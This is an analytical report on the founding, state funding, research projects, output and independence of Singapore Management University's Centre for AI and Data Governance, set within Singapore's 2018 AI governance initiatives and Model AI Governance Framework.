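# Singapore Management University's Centre for AI and Data Governance: its founding, its state grant and what became of it

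## Singapore's three AI governance initiatives of June 2018

The Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG) was a research centre in the law school of Singapore Management University (SMU). It opened on 24 September 2018 with a five-year state grant of S$4.5 million and studied the law and policy of artificial intelligence. In 2024 it merged with the school's Centre for Computational Law to form the Centre for Digital Law. The grant was one of three AI governance initiatives that the government had announced in June 2018. The other two, an advisory council and a discussion paper, explain much of what the state wanted from the researchers.

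Three state bodies backed the package. The National Research Foundation (NRF), which funds research programmes, had committed up to S$150 million over five years to AI Singapore, the national AI programme, according to Marketing-Interactive's *SG Advisory Council formed to create ethical AI and data guidelines*. MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026) confirms that the NRF is still one of the programme's drivers. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecommunications and media and is also responsible for developing the digital economy. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the data protection regulator, takes enforcement decisions and advises the government on data protection.

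PDPC and IMDA are legally the same body, since the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 designates IMDA as the PDPC. The current commissioner, Denise Wong, is also an assistant chief executive of IMDA, according to PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026). So the same agency issued the discussion paper as PDPC and was advised by the council as IMDA, and its duties included both promoting and regulating the industry.

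### The package and its purpose

S. Iswaran, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the initiatives on 5 June 2018 at Innovfest Unbound, a technology conference. They were an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, a PDPC discussion paper on responsible AI, and a five-year Research Programme on the Governance of AI and Data Use, which the government had awarded to SMU. IMDA's fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), calls the three "interlinked". The council would use the discussion paper to frame its deliberations, and the Research Programme would use research and conferences to support the council and inform debate in government and industry.

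The documents at this point refer to a programme, not yet a centre. In July PDPC's commissioner, Tan Kiat How, told a privacy conference that SMU's law school would establish an "independent research centre". He said the aim was to build up a body of knowledge on the legal and policy issues and a pool of people who understood them (*Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*, 2018).

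*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2019), a set of slides by PDPC's deputy commissioner, Yeong, shows the structure in more detail. It includes an executive committee of NRF, AI Singapore, IMDA and SMU, and a management team from SMU. A roundtable of sector regulators and public agencies was to provide the regulators' point of view, and the Advisory Council that of industry and consumers. The council was also to provide "insight and guidance" to the Research Programme, so the two were meant to support each other. The programme was therefore somewhat less "independent" than the word suggests, since two state agencies had seats on its executive committee and a council appointed by the minister was to help guide its work. The slides show only the planned structure and give no example of the council steering a particular piece of research.

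Officials justified the initiatives largely on commercial grounds. IMDA's fact sheet described trust as key to a digital economy, because it would let industry innovate while consumers kept their confidence. In *Speech by Mr S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information* (2018), Iswaran said good regulation was needed "to enable innovation by building public trust". Tan explained that strict data protection law may earn a country a reputation for protecting consumers but somewhat hinder business and innovation. If the regulator stays silent, public trust may be low and consumers may be slow to adopt the technology. Singapore was looking for a "viable middle ground".

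Neither speech contains evidence that distrust was holding back AI in Singapore. Tan's only figures on AI came from McKinsey and were about global investment. The policy assumed that companies need public trust before AI can spread, which is plausible, but the government had not measured this.

### The discussion paper

PDPC presented its *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) as a preliminary analysis of the commercial use of AI. The regulator argued that rules made too early could distort how AI develops, so governance should be "light-touch" and neutral between technologies. It hoped that companies and trade bodies would write their own voluntary codes.

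The paper rests on two principles. The first is that decisions made by AI, or with its help, should be explainable, transparent and fair. A decision is explainable if the company can account for it in non-technical terms to the people affected. PDPC left open whether being able to verify a decision would suffice when a system is too opaque to explain this way. Transparency includes telling customers how and when a company uses AI in decisions about them, and fairness mostly means avoiding unintended discrimination, from the training data onward. The second principle is that AI systems should be human-centric. PDPC interpreted this as a duty to avoid foreseeable physical, psychological, emotional or economic harm, or at least to minimise it where a greater good is at stake.

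A four-stage framework turns the principles into steps for a company:

1. Set the objectives. The company should be able to explain how its AI works or, where it cannot (neural networks are PDPC's example), at least verify that the system performs as expected. It should also know where its data came from.
2. Choose organisational measures, such as assigning responsibility to departments, assessing risks, keeping an audit trail and updating models periodically.
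3. Manage relations with consumers. PDPC listed disclosure that AI is in use, explanations, a feedback channel, a way to ask for review of a decision and, in some cases, an option to opt out.
4. Decide how much a human should be involved, given how probable and how severe harm to the customer would be.

For the last step, PDPC distinguished three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the system suggests options and a person makes the final decision. With a human "over the loop", the person chooses the goal first and the system proposes ways to reach it, as a navigation system does. With the human "out of the loop", the system acts on its own within preset limits; the example is a cleaning robot that maps its own route and avoids forbidden zones. A company might well choose to keep a human in the loop where harm is both likely and severe.

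PDPC thanked thirteen public-sector bodies, eight companies and trade groups (among them Amazon Web Services, Facebook and Microsoft) and one doctor for feedback that informed the draft. The list included no consumer association, though the main aim was consumer trust. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, had collaborated on the paper from early on and was the first to take the work further. In November 2018 it published its own principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms that use AI.

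### The Advisory Council

Iswaran named the council's chairman, V.K. Rajah, in June 2018 and its full membership on 30 August. Rajah had been a High Court judge, then a Judge of Appeal from 2007 to 2014 and Attorney-General from 2014 to 2017, according to a speaker's biography from the International Bar Association (IBA, 2025).

There were eleven members, Rajah included. IMDA's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI* (2018) gives their posts at the time:

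| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Law | V.K. Rajah (chairman), Essex Court Chambers Duxton |
| Large technology companies | Jenni Aldrich, Google; Andreas Ebert, Microsoft; Sara Yu Siying, Alibaba |
| Banking and investment | Piyush Gupta, DBS Group; Chia Song Hwee, Temasek International; Amit Anand, Jungle Ventures |
| Other companies | Chen Wei, Social Credits; Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa, Parrot Social |
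| University and public bodies | Chan Heng Chee, Singapore University of Technology and Design; Peter Ho, National Supercomputing Centre steering committee |

Eight of the eleven members held posts in companies. In its August announcement, IMDA (2018) described the members as international leaders in AI, local companies keen to use it, and "advocates of social and consumer interests", but did not say who the advocates were. None of the members' affiliations was a consumer organisation, though some members may well have spoken for consumers.

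The council's first task was to help IMDA consult the ethics boards of companies about private-sector uses of AI, consumer representatives about what the public expected and would accept, and investors about weighing ethics before they put money into AI businesses. It was also to help the government develop ethical standards and governance frameworks, and to publish guidelines and codes of practice. Companies could choose whether to adopt any of these.

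In June IMDA had also planned two supporting bodies, a Legal and Technical Expert Panel and a Panel of International Experts. The arrangement announced in August was looser. A secretariat would support the council, and members could call on technical, legal, ethics and international experts and on representatives of consumers and civil society. It is unclear whether either panel ever met as a formal body.

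The council first met on 30 November 2018, and Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, attended. All eleven members appear in the official photograph. According to IMDA's account of the meeting, they discussed the PDPC paper, made many suggestions for improving the draft framework, and called for wider consultation on it. The account does not list the suggestions, so it is hard to tell which later changes came from the council.

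### From the paper to the Model Framework

Less than eight weeks later, on 23 January 2019, Iswaran released PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In the foreword, he described it as an adaptation of the June paper, and PDPC credited the council's advice in the introduction. The Framework kept both principles almost word for word but acknowledged that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are unattainable. According to IMDA (2019), the Framework recommended measures companies could implement, whereas the paper had identified areas for them to consider.

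PDPC also rearranged the four stages, and a year later it renamed two of the resulting areas:

| Discussion paper, June 2018 | First edition, January 2019 | Second edition, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | No separate area; much of the content moved to operations management | As in 2019 |
| Organisational governance measures | Internal governance; operations management | As in 2019 |
| Consumer relationship management | Customer relationship management | Stakeholder interaction and communication |
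| Decision-making and risk assessment | Determining the AI decision-making model | Determining the level of human involvement |

The decision about human involvement moved from last place to second, which makes better sense because the level of risk determines how much care the other steps need. PDPC illustrated the method with an online shop that wants to recommend food automatically. A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides what to buy, so the shop can leave the human out of the loop. But it should review that choice from time to time. If the system keeps promoting sugary drinks to certain people, and concern about diabetes has grown, the shop should consider adjusting the model.

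The rest of the guidance is closer to ordinary corporate compliance. Under internal governance, a company gives named staff or departments responsibility for its AI and secures the support of top management and the board. Under operations management, it traces where its data came from, checks it for bias, uses separate data for training and testing, and documents how the system reaches its results. Under customer relations, it tells people that it uses AI and decides what explanations to give them. PDPC aimed the guidance at organisations that deploy AI at scale, not those that only update office software that contains some AI. Following the Framework does not excuse a company from any existing law.

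PDPC invited feedback until 30 June 2019 (PDPC, *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation*, 2019) and released the second edition on 21 January 2020, again at Davos. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) added examples from companies to each section and new measures on robustness, reproducibility and auditability. It also clarified that a company may consider the nature and reversibility of a harm, as well as its probability and severity, when deciding how far a human should be involved. PDPC released a self-assessment guide and a collection of use cases with the second edition.

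In both editions, PDPC left legal liability, intellectual property and AI's effects on society, such as those on jobs and competition, out of the Framework and named the SMU centre as a place to explore them. In 2019 it wrote that these issues "will be explored separately" through CAIDG or other forums. In 2020 it softened this to "can be explored" through platforms such as CAIDG. Directing these questions to the centre is different from giving it a role in writing the Framework.

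### What became of the council

The fullest official account of the council's work is a written answer to Parliament on 3 February 2020 from Iswaran's ministry, the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI, 2020). The ministry said the council had gathered industry views, advised on both editions of the Framework and contributed to the self-assessment guide and the use cases. It also said the council guided the Research Programme at SMU, as envisaged in Yeong's slides, but again gave no example.

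When asked a month later about binding rules for AI, MCI (2020) replied that it had no immediate plans for new laws because the technology was still at an early stage. It pointed instead to the Framework, the council and the Research Programme.

Later references to the council are sparse. Asia Tech x Singapore (2021), a technology event, still listed Rajah as chairman in July 2021. On 21 April 2023 MCI (2023) told Parliament that it engaged industry through "our Advisory Council", and named DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft as companies that had adopted the Framework. Executives from DBS and Microsoft had served on the council. The ministry mentioned the council again, in the present tense, in an answer of 9 May 2023, which appears to be the last official reference to it.

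There appears to be no public record of the council's dissolution. It may still exist on paper, or it may have lapsed without an announcement. In February 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council. Wong chairs it, ministers sit on it, and its job is to lead national AI projects in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare (Mothership, 2026). It is therefore not an obvious successor to a panel of mostly business figures advising on ethics.

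## The grant competition and the founding of the centre

On 5 January 2018, five months before Iswaran announced the package, NRF and IMDA invited Singapore's institutes of higher learning, such as its universities, and public research institutions to submit proposals to run the Research Programme. OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, summarised the terms from the state's online grant portal.

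### The call for proposals

The agencies set three objectives for the programme:

1. Promote cutting-edge thinking and practice in AI and data policy and regulation.
2. Inform the making of such policy in Singapore through research publications and events.
3. Establish Singapore as a "global thought leader" in the field.

Only one of these, informing policy, is about Singapore's own rules. Thought leadership is a matter of reputation and hard to measure.

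The host institution was to publish in academic journals and books, issue working papers, run seminars, and hold conferences where researchers and policy thinkers could meet. It was also to follow developments abroad. IMDA added in its June release, carried by PR Newswire as *Singapore Implements Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives*, that the events should clarify regulatory issues and their impact. The funding was to last five years because AI and the use of data were still evolving.

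The call also prescribed how the programme should be run. The host's faculty would form a Management Team. The state would oversee the research through an Executive Committee of senior representatives from government agencies such as NRF and IMDA. An external Advisory Panel of experts from the public and private sectors, industry and the legal community would advise that committee.

### The award

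The competition took exactly five months. On 5 June 2018, the day of Iswaran's speech, Singapore Management University (2018) announced that its law school had won S$4.5 million over five years and would set up a centre to do the work. It was the school's largest research grant since it opened in 2007, until NRF gave S$15 million to the school's Centre for Computational Law in 2020. Several institutions had applied, but there appears to be no public record of who the others were or why SMU won.

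It is less clear which NRF scheme the money came from. A project page on the website of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, *Research Programme on the Governance of AI and Data Use (RPGAIDU)*, names the Smart Systems Strategic Research Programme. But in the centre's working paper *How to address the AI Governance discussion?*, Remolina and Seah (2019) credited NRF's "Emerging Area Research Project Funding Initiative".

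Both names could be right. The National Research Foundation's *Smart Nation and Digital Economy* describes a funding initiative as a grant scheme that has its own deliverables and criteria and is managed by an implementing agency. A strategic research programme might be a larger fund that pays for several such schemes, but this is a guess, because NRF does not appear to have published a description of the Smart Systems programme. If only one name is right, it is probably the working paper's, since the paper dates from the second year of the grant and funders usually prescribe the wording of such credits.

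The same arrangement might explain IMDA's part. The university thanked both agencies for the grant, but the centre describes it on its website as an NRF grant that IMDA administers. NRF may well have supplied all the money and left IMDA to manage it.

### The size of the grant

The grant was worth about US$3.3 million at the time, according to Asian Scientist's *SMU Launches US$3.3 Million Center For AI And Data Governance* (2018). It averaged S$0.9 million a year, or S$112,500 for each of the centre's eight projects if split evenly. That split is only illustrative, because the centre also had to pay for events and administration, and there appears to be no published budget.

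AI Singapore's S$150 million over five years, which *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also records, was about 33 times the SMU grant. The SMU grant is easier to compare with the single projects funded through AI Singapore's calls for proposals. OpenGov Asia's *Deepening national AI capabilities* (2018) gives the limits for the first research call, which was mostly for technical work. AI Singapore's *AI Governance Research Grant Call* gives the limits, including overheads, for a 2023 call on governance.

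| Funding | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Singapore, whole programme | S$150 million | 5 years | S$30 million |
| CAIDG, whole grant | S$4.5 million | 5 years | S$900,000 |
| CAIDG, one of eight projects (even split) | S$562,500 | 5 years | S$112,500 |
| AI Singapore research call, 2018, upper tier | up to S$1 million | up to 3 years | about S$333,000 |
| AI Singapore research call, 2018, lower tier | up to S$500,000 | up to 3 years | about S$167,000 |
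| AI Singapore governance call, 2023, several lead researchers | up to S$800,000 | up to 3 years | about S$267,000 |
| AI Singapore governance call, 2023, one lead researcher | up to S$300,000 | up to 3 years | S$100,000 |

The yearly averages for the calls assume the maximum award over the full three years. On these figures, each CAIDG project had roughly the funding that AI Singapore later offered a single governance researcher. Legal research needs little equipment, so the money would mostly have gone on people and events, but it did not pay for a separate staff for each project. In a June 2020 newsletter, the Centre for AI & Data Governance (2020) listed four research associates and one administrative manager. Law professors led the projects alongside their other work.

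### The launch and the eight projects

The centre opened on 24 September 2018 with a panel discussion at SMU. The speakers were Janil Puthucheary, the senior minister of state; Urs Gasser, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society; and Malavika Jayaram, executive director of Digital Asia Hub, a research organisation. Yeong, PDPC's deputy commissioner and an assistant chief executive of IMDA, moderated. The launch was part of a workshop in a series on AI that the Berkman Klein Center held around the world.

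In its launch announcement, Singapore Management University (2018) said the new centre would support the Advisory Council and promote thought leadership. The Berkman Klein Center's *SMU Leverages Multi-Disciplinary Expertise, Launches Centre for AI and Data Governance* (2018) repeated that sentence. Goh Yihan, the dean of the law school, became the first director.

The university divided the work into three streams and eight projects. The last column gives the project leads as they appear in the 2020 newsletter:

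| Stream | Project | What it was to study | Lead in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Society | Trustworthy AI | Ethical and social sides of trust in AI | Gary Chan |
| AI and Society | Privacy and data protection | Use of big data to carry out tasks | Warren Chik |
| AI and Society | Transforming labour force | How AI will change Singapore's workforce | Mark Findlay |
| AI and Industry | Automated and connected vehicles | Law, ethics and regulation of data-driven transport | Chen Siyuan |
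| AI and Industry | Dispute resolution | Effects of AI on preventing and managing disputes | Nadja Alexander |
| AI and Industry | Fintech policy | Opportunities and challenges for the financial system | Aurelio Gurrea-Martínez |
| AI and Commercialisation | Intellectual property | How AI challenges existing norms | Liu Kung-Chung |
| AI and Commercialisation | Data logistics and transnational trade | Effects of AI and big data on international commerce | Henry Gao |

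A few months later, PDPC left several of these topics out of the Model Framework. Intellectual property and jobs each had a project, and liability would come up in the work on vehicles. Competition, which PDPC also left out, had no project of its own.

SMU had promised an interdisciplinary programme drawing on its schools of business, information systems and social sciences. But all eight leads in 2020 appear to have been legal scholars, so the other schools probably played a smaller part than the announcements suggested.

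The centre was founded in 2018, although its website gives the year as 2019. The launch announcement, Goh's message in the newsletter and the working paper by Remolina and Seah all point to September 2018. On the same web page, the centre wrote in August 2023 that it was "five years on", which also fits 2018. The most likely source of the error is that 2019 was, as the newsletter puts it, the centre's first full year of operation. The numbering of its research papers may have added to the confusion, since the series in Centre for AI & Data Governance's *Our Research* begins with No. 2019/01, a paper dated 1 November 2018.

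### Partners and the Expert Panel

Five institutes had agreed to work with the centre by the time of the launch:

- Harvard's Berkman Klein Center
- Queen Mary University of London's Centre for Commercial Law Studies
- the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society
- Digital Asia Hub
- IDC Herzliya's Zvi Meitar Institute for Legal Implications of Emerging Technologies, in Israel

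Most of the planned collaboration was fairly loose, such as joint seminars and exchanges of researchers, but two plans were more definite. Queen Mary would join a pilot study on trustworthy AI, and Dov Greenbaum, director of the Zvi Meitar Institute, would lead SMU students through a year-long project on an emerging technology, ending in a publishable paper. In June the university had named five experts, one from each institute, who had committed to working with the centre, so the partnerships may have depended a good deal on individual academics.

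The Expert Panel had sixteen members, whom the university expected to provide "international know-how and connections":

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities abroad | Bart Custers, Leiden; Urs Gasser, Harvard; Daniel Martin Katz, Chicago-Kent; Ian Kerr, Ottawa; Andrew Murray, London School of Economics |
| SMU | Steven Miller, vice provost for research |
| Technology companies | Antony Cook and Richard Koh, Microsoft; Denis Therien, Element AI; Chang Zi Qian, Intelllex |
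| Law firms | Koh Chia-Ling, OC Queen Street; Sophie Mathur, Linklaters; Rajesh Sreenivasan, Rajah & Tann |
| Banking | Joey Pang, DBS Bank |
| Government | Joan Janssen, Ministry of Law; Jacqueline Poh, Prime Minister's Office |

Half of the members worked for companies or law firms. Microsoft, which later sponsored one of the centre's projects, had two seats, more than any other organisation. Microsoft and DBS also had executives on the Advisory Council. Neither body had a member from a consumer organisation or a trade union, although one project was about the future of work.

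It is unclear whether this was the external panel that the January call had prescribed. Its mix of members fits the description, but the panel in the call was to advise an Executive Committee of officials, whereas SMU presented the Expert Panel as a source of contacts and expertise for the centre. The announcement did not give its members power to approve or stop research.

### How independent was the centre?

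The call had put senior officials on the Executive Committee, and Yeong's slides still showed them there in 2019. But the committee listed in the 2020 newsletter appears to consist of three SMU academics: Goh as lead principal investigator, Findlay as director (he had taken over from Goh that April) and Chik as deputy director.

It seems more likely that a committee with officials on it oversaw the grant, and that the newsletter showed only the three people who ran the centre, since those three closely match the Management Team in the call. The agencies may instead have given up their seats. The centre also reported "more than exceeding our KPIs" in its first year in the newsletter, so somebody, presumably the funders, had set it performance targets. It did not describe them.

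When Singapore Management University won the grant, Goh said the "ultimate aim" was to produce industry-relevant policy recommendations that would help the government advance the digital economy, according to a university notice. Researchers with that aim have a reason to choose questions the government wants answered, even if no official interferes.

Goh's July 2019 speech in Tokyo, which Remolina and Seah published as their working paper, shows how close the centre was to official policy. He counted the centre among the initiatives that had won Singapore an international award for AI governance that April, and he endorsed the government's decision not to set prescriptive rules. He also planned to discuss who helps shape the data-driven economy and what the AI debate was missing. But a single speech to a foreign audience is weak evidence about the centre's research. Findlay wrote in 2020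 that he wanted the centre to be a "safe space" for critical discussion of AI and big data. There appears to be no public case of an agency blocking or altering the centre's work.

V.K. Rajah had the clearest overlap of roles. The university appointed him chairman of the law school's advisory board from July 2017, six months before the call opened (Singapore Management University, 2017). In November 2017 he also began a two-year term as a Distinguished Fellow of the school, which involved informal talks with students and faculty, according to Singapore Management University's *Justice Chao Hick Tin and Mr VK Rajah named Distinguished Fellows* (2018). In June 2018 he also became chairman of the Advisory Council. He praised the new centre at the launch, where the university introduced him only as the council's chairman.

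Rajah held both chairs for at least three years. Asia Tech x Singapore still listed him as head of the council in July 2021. He remained chairman of the school's board until Ang Cheng Hock, the Deputy Attorney-General, succeeded him on 1 July 2023. In Singapore Management University's (2023) announcement of that change, the new dean, Lee Pey Woan, credited Rajah with gathering the "wide industry support that enabled the setting up" of the centre.

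Rajah had helped to bring about the centre that his council was to guide, and he chaired a board of the school that ran it. None of this shows that he influenced the award. The board advised the school mainly on teaching, internships and exchanges, and he became head of the council only in the month SMU won.

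## What the centre did under the grant, 2018 to 2022

The call for proposals had asked the winner to publish, hold events and inform policy. Publications and events are easy to count, and the law school counted them every year. SMU School of Law's *Embracing Change in an Evolving World* gives the figures for 2019. SMU Yong Pung How School of Law's *Shaping the Future of Law*, its *Research Report 2021* (2022) and a second *Shaping the Future of Law* (2024), which covers 2022, give those for 2020 to 2022.

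### Output and targets

| Year | Working papers | Research articles | Seminars | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16 | 12 | 28 | |
| 2020 | 18 | 8 | 9 | |
| 2021 | 34 | 23 | 17 | 4 books, 1 conference |
| 2022 | 18 | 15 | 7 | |
| Total | 86 | 58 | 61 | |

The totals probably count some work twice, since working papers often become articles later. The centre's series also includes at least one paper older than the grant. No. 2019/06, a study of initial coin offerings, dates from 20 May 2018, about two weeks before SMU won the award.

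The jump to 34 papers in 2021 is hard to explain from the series alone. The centre's staff profile *Josephine Seah* (2021) lists a paper dated 29 July 2021 as only No. 7 for that year. Either the centre issued papers much faster after July, or the 34 include some that members published elsewhere. Seminars fell by two thirds in 2020, when the pandemic began, and never returned to their 2019 level.

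The centre's claim that it exceeded its targets in the first year cannot be checked, because neither the centre nor its funders appear to have published the targets. The school's annual figures do not include targets either.

### Two early papers

In *Contracts Formed by Software*, one of the first papers, Ooi (2019) asked what happens in contract law when software settles the terms and neither party has seen them. Under the "objective theory", a contract binds two parties if each appears to intend to be bound by its terms. "Passive" software raises no difficulty because it only passes on what a person has decided. "Active" software decides whether to contract and on what terms, so it is hard to say that its user intended them. Ooi rejected two existing approaches. He argued that treating software as a mere tool is too harsh because it binds the user to every malfunction, and that treating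 it as the user's agent credits it with unrealistic abilities. He proposed that users should be able to accept in advance any contract their software makes within limits they have set. For example, a retailer whose program may buy stock at up to S$10 a unit would already have agreed to a purchase at S$9. If the software made an error, the contract would still stand unless the other side had reason to know of the error.

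This solution depends on somebody being able to notice the error, which is doubtful when both sides use software. In *Rethinking mistake in the age of algorithms*, a note on the cryptocurrency case *Quoine*, Ooi and Soh (2020) conceded that with some kinds of automated software it may be impossible to find that anyone knew or should have known of the mistake. They thought the approach of the dissenting judge, Lord Mance, might solve the problem.

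The paper by Remolina and Seah, which is the text of Goh's 2019 speech in Tokyo, is closer to government policy. Goh argued that Singapore's approach to AI follows from its Smart Nation plan, which aims to make the country a trusted place to test and deploy the technology. He said AI is too new for firm rules, so companies should try out voluntary measures and report back, and the government can learn what might later become regulation. He then raised three problems. The first was security. Hackers had recently taken the records of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, the country's largest healthcare group. The second was participation. Few citizens have the skills to use the government's open data, and in one trial elderly residents covered the sensors in their homes with towels. Third, he doubted that good governance could settle deeper questions, such as what people in an ageing society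 want from a longer life.

The speech is better at describing the policy than at testing it. Its main example of the Model Framework in practice is UCARE.AI, a company that predicts hospital bills. Goh accepts that automated predictions would in effect end discrimination by income or insurance cover, despite warning a few pages earlier that AI can discriminate because of the data developers choose to train it on.

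### Findlay's directorship

Mark Findlay took over from Goh as director in 2020. Goh gave the date as 1 April in that June's newsletter, *Centre for AI & Data Governance*. The new dean, Lee, gave it as 1 January in *Centre for AI and Data Governance Change of Directorship*. April is more likely, because Goh was writing about his own departure two months after it, and Lee almost three years after.

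Findlay's agenda was partly in place before he became director. He had been a deputy director since the launch, and he and Josephine Seah, a research associate trained in sociology, had already started the AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia. The hub was meant to get researchers, developers, policy designers and the public talking to each other, and to let developers "road-test" ethical principles on real problems. It began with focus groups where developers discussed fairness.

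*An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use* (Findlay and Seah, 2020) sets out the reasoning behind the hub. States, international bodies and technology companies had responded to fears about AI by issuing broad ethical principles from the top down. The people who build AI had little say in writing these principles, and Findlay and Seah thought it unclear how well they understood them or had made them their own. The paper offered a method called "shared fairness" to fill this gap. Nearly every set of AI principles includes fairness, but the word can refer to procedures, the distribution of benefits, how people treat each other or the information they receive. The researchers therefore asked how developers, especially young ones, assign responsibility for fairness in the products they help to make. In the version for a United Nations-linked conference in September 2020, Findlay and Seah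 concluded that ethics in this work is "relational", meaning that it depends on how people and technical systems work together and no one person can supply it.

In a speech the year before, Goh had praised the government's Model Framework for turning principles into practical steps for companies, while Findlay and Seah doubted that such principles reach the people who write the code. The two views are compatible, since the Model Framework is more practical than most statements of principle. Focus groups cannot show how common the problem is among developers.

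#### Pandemic surveillance

The pandemic was the centre's largest theme. In the first half of 2020 its members wrote about contact tracing, personal data and the position of workers on digital platforms. In *Ethics, AI, Mass Data and Pandemic Challenges*, Findlay, Loke and colleagues (2020) warned that infection-tracing technology could have serious ethical consequences in the medium and long term. They compared it with surveillance in other fields, such as finance, according to SMU Centre for Digital Law's *COVID 19 Responses A Living Archive* (2024).

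Findlay and Remolina (2020) followed the warning with proposals in *Regulating Personal Data Usage in COVID-19 Control Conditions*. They accepted that tracing might be necessary for a time, provided it worked, but worried mainly about what would happen to the data afterwards. Nobody could say when the crisis would end, and the decision to declare it over might be political or economic, so they wanted protections from the start, including automatic expiry dates and barriers between databases. They also proposed three new institutions. An independent COVID Personal Data Commissioner would hear complaints, rule on requests for data and license the technologies. Self-regulation units would each look after one technology and eventually shut it down. Volunteer and community groups would have a formal role alongside them.

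Findlay and Remolina anticipated the objection that this would be costly and suggested housing the commissioner inside an existing authority. But they preferred a new agency, because many data protection regulators cannot examine how the state itself uses data. This is true in Singapore, where the Personal Data Protection Act does not apply to public agencies. The paper is weaker on why governments and companies would give up data they had gained in the crisis. Findlay and Remolina offered two reasons, future public trust and a good reputation, and admitted that they were speculating. Both rewards would come later, while the data are useful immediately. There appears to be no record of Singapore setting up any of the three institutions.

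The paper is also evidence about how independent the centre was. NRF funded the research, and the paper, which carried the usual note that the opinions were the authors' own, called for tighter control of state surveillance. So Findlay's "safe space" for critical discussion seems to have been real to some extent. But the authors wrote for governments in general and were fairly gentle about their own, noting only "growing disquiet" over data from SafeEntry, the compulsory check-in system.

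Two later papers moved from protecting data to involving the public. Findlay (2020), in *Ethics, Rule of Law and Pandemic Responses*, argued that ethical assurances did not resolve people's reservations about surveillance, and that citizens needed both some part in emergency policymaking and legal remedies if the state infringed their rights. Wee and Findlay (2020), in *AI and Data Use*, argued that distrust also makes the technology less useful and less accurate. They wanted citizens to take part at every stage, from a system's design to its shutdown. In January 2021 the centre published a paper on migrant workers in Singapore, a group that Findlay and Remolina had named as especially vulnerable.

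#### AI in Community

On 16 June 2021 the centre launched "AI in Community", a programme of research and public outreach modelled on Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Findlay's reason, given in his slides, *CAIDG's World-First in Researching AI and Big Data Regulation*, was that much of the work on ethical and trusted AI "has missed the mark" on what people think is important. People in Singapore worried about their jobs, driverless vehicles, robots and the safety of their health data. The press release, Singapore Management University (2021), used the softer wording "could be said to have missed the mark". The criticism also applied to the centre's own early work, since trustworthy AI had been one of its eight projects from the beginning.

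The programme had five areas:

- "Kampong ethics", from the Malay word for village, on trust between people and machines within communities
- smart cities that use AI to improve residents' lives
- digital self-determination, or people's control over data about themselves
- open finance, which would let customers take their data from one bank to another, for example
- "positive surveillance", on whether monitoring and privacy can coexist after the pandemic

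Findlay wanted communities to influence the design of AI. The university added that people would be able to discuss where AI is inappropriate, and asked, for instance, how many would go to a robot dentist. But it also said that AI would "no longer be seen as a problem, but as a solution". These aims conflict somewhat, because a community that is free to decide may conclude that a particular system is a problem. The launch materials describe no way of measuring whether trust had grown or a developer had changed a product.

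In August 2022 the centre posted an item on kampong ethics, and its paper series that year included a study of trust in robots in the community. Findlay edited a special issue of the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal* on AI and data governance, which was due in January 2023, just after his term ended.

### The Microsoft dialogue

Besides its state grant, the centre received money from Microsoft, which sponsored the SMU-Microsoft Asian Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue held its first roundtable on 16 January 2020 with more than eight academic partners from the Asia-Pacific region. There appears to be no public record of how much Microsoft paid.

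Centre for AI & Data Governance gave the main purpose as fostering "the exchange of views on the governance of AI in Asia" and deepening research collaboration. No Asia-wide initiative brought researchers on the subject together. The centre hoped to make governance more coherent across the region where countries agreed, while recognising where they did not. Goh was more ambitious and wanted it to become a leading forum for resolving regulatory issues in Asia.

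When the pandemic stopped travel, the centre planned webinars from Seoul and Tokyo instead. That October it held an event with institutes at Seoul National University and the University of Tokyo, probably as part of this plan. The event followed a joint report on Asian responses to COVID-19.

Microsoft already had ties to the centre. According to SMU School of Law, Antony Cook, one of Microsoft's two members on the Expert Panel, also sat on the school's advisory board and its advisory council for law and technology in 2019. In October 2020 the centre announced a Microsoft bursary.

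Coherent rules across Asia would suit Microsoft, which sells the same products in many countries, but researchers and governments often want them too. At the centre's conference on AI and commercial law in December 2019, Microsoft's regional director for public policy, Marcus Bartley Johns, predicted that AI governance would converge at a high level. There appears to be no public evidence that Microsoft chose the speakers or shaped the conclusions. The more reasonable concern is that a forum dependent on Microsoft's money has little incentive to study questions such as the market power of large technology companies. Competition was already missing from the centre's eight projects.

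### Did the centre influence policy?

The strongest claim for the centre's influence comes from outside the centre. *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (Ferenczy, 2025) describes the Advisory Council and the Research Programme and says that "these efforts resulted in" the Model Framework of January 2019. This is right about the council, whose advice PDPC credited in the Framework's introduction. But the centre's work is very unlikely to have led to the Framework, because the centre opened only four months before the Framework appeared and more than three months after the discussion paper behind it. The first papers in the centre's series were also about other subjects: contracts and the taxation of automation.

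Goh's account also suggests that the centre did not help write the Framework. In the speech that Remolina and Seah published, he traced the Framework to a six-month consultation that began in June 2018 and named a World Economic Forum centre as a key partner in developing it. He described his own centre as a separate initiative that "will support" the council. He praised both the Framework and his centre, so the speech would have been an obvious place to mention it if the centre had helped.

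It is more plausible that the centre contributed to the second edition, in January 2020, because it was by then over a year old and PDPC had invited public comments. But PDPC mentions the centre in that edition when discussing topics the edition leaves out, and the ministry credited the council with the advice. Members of the centre may still have commented individually or through the council.

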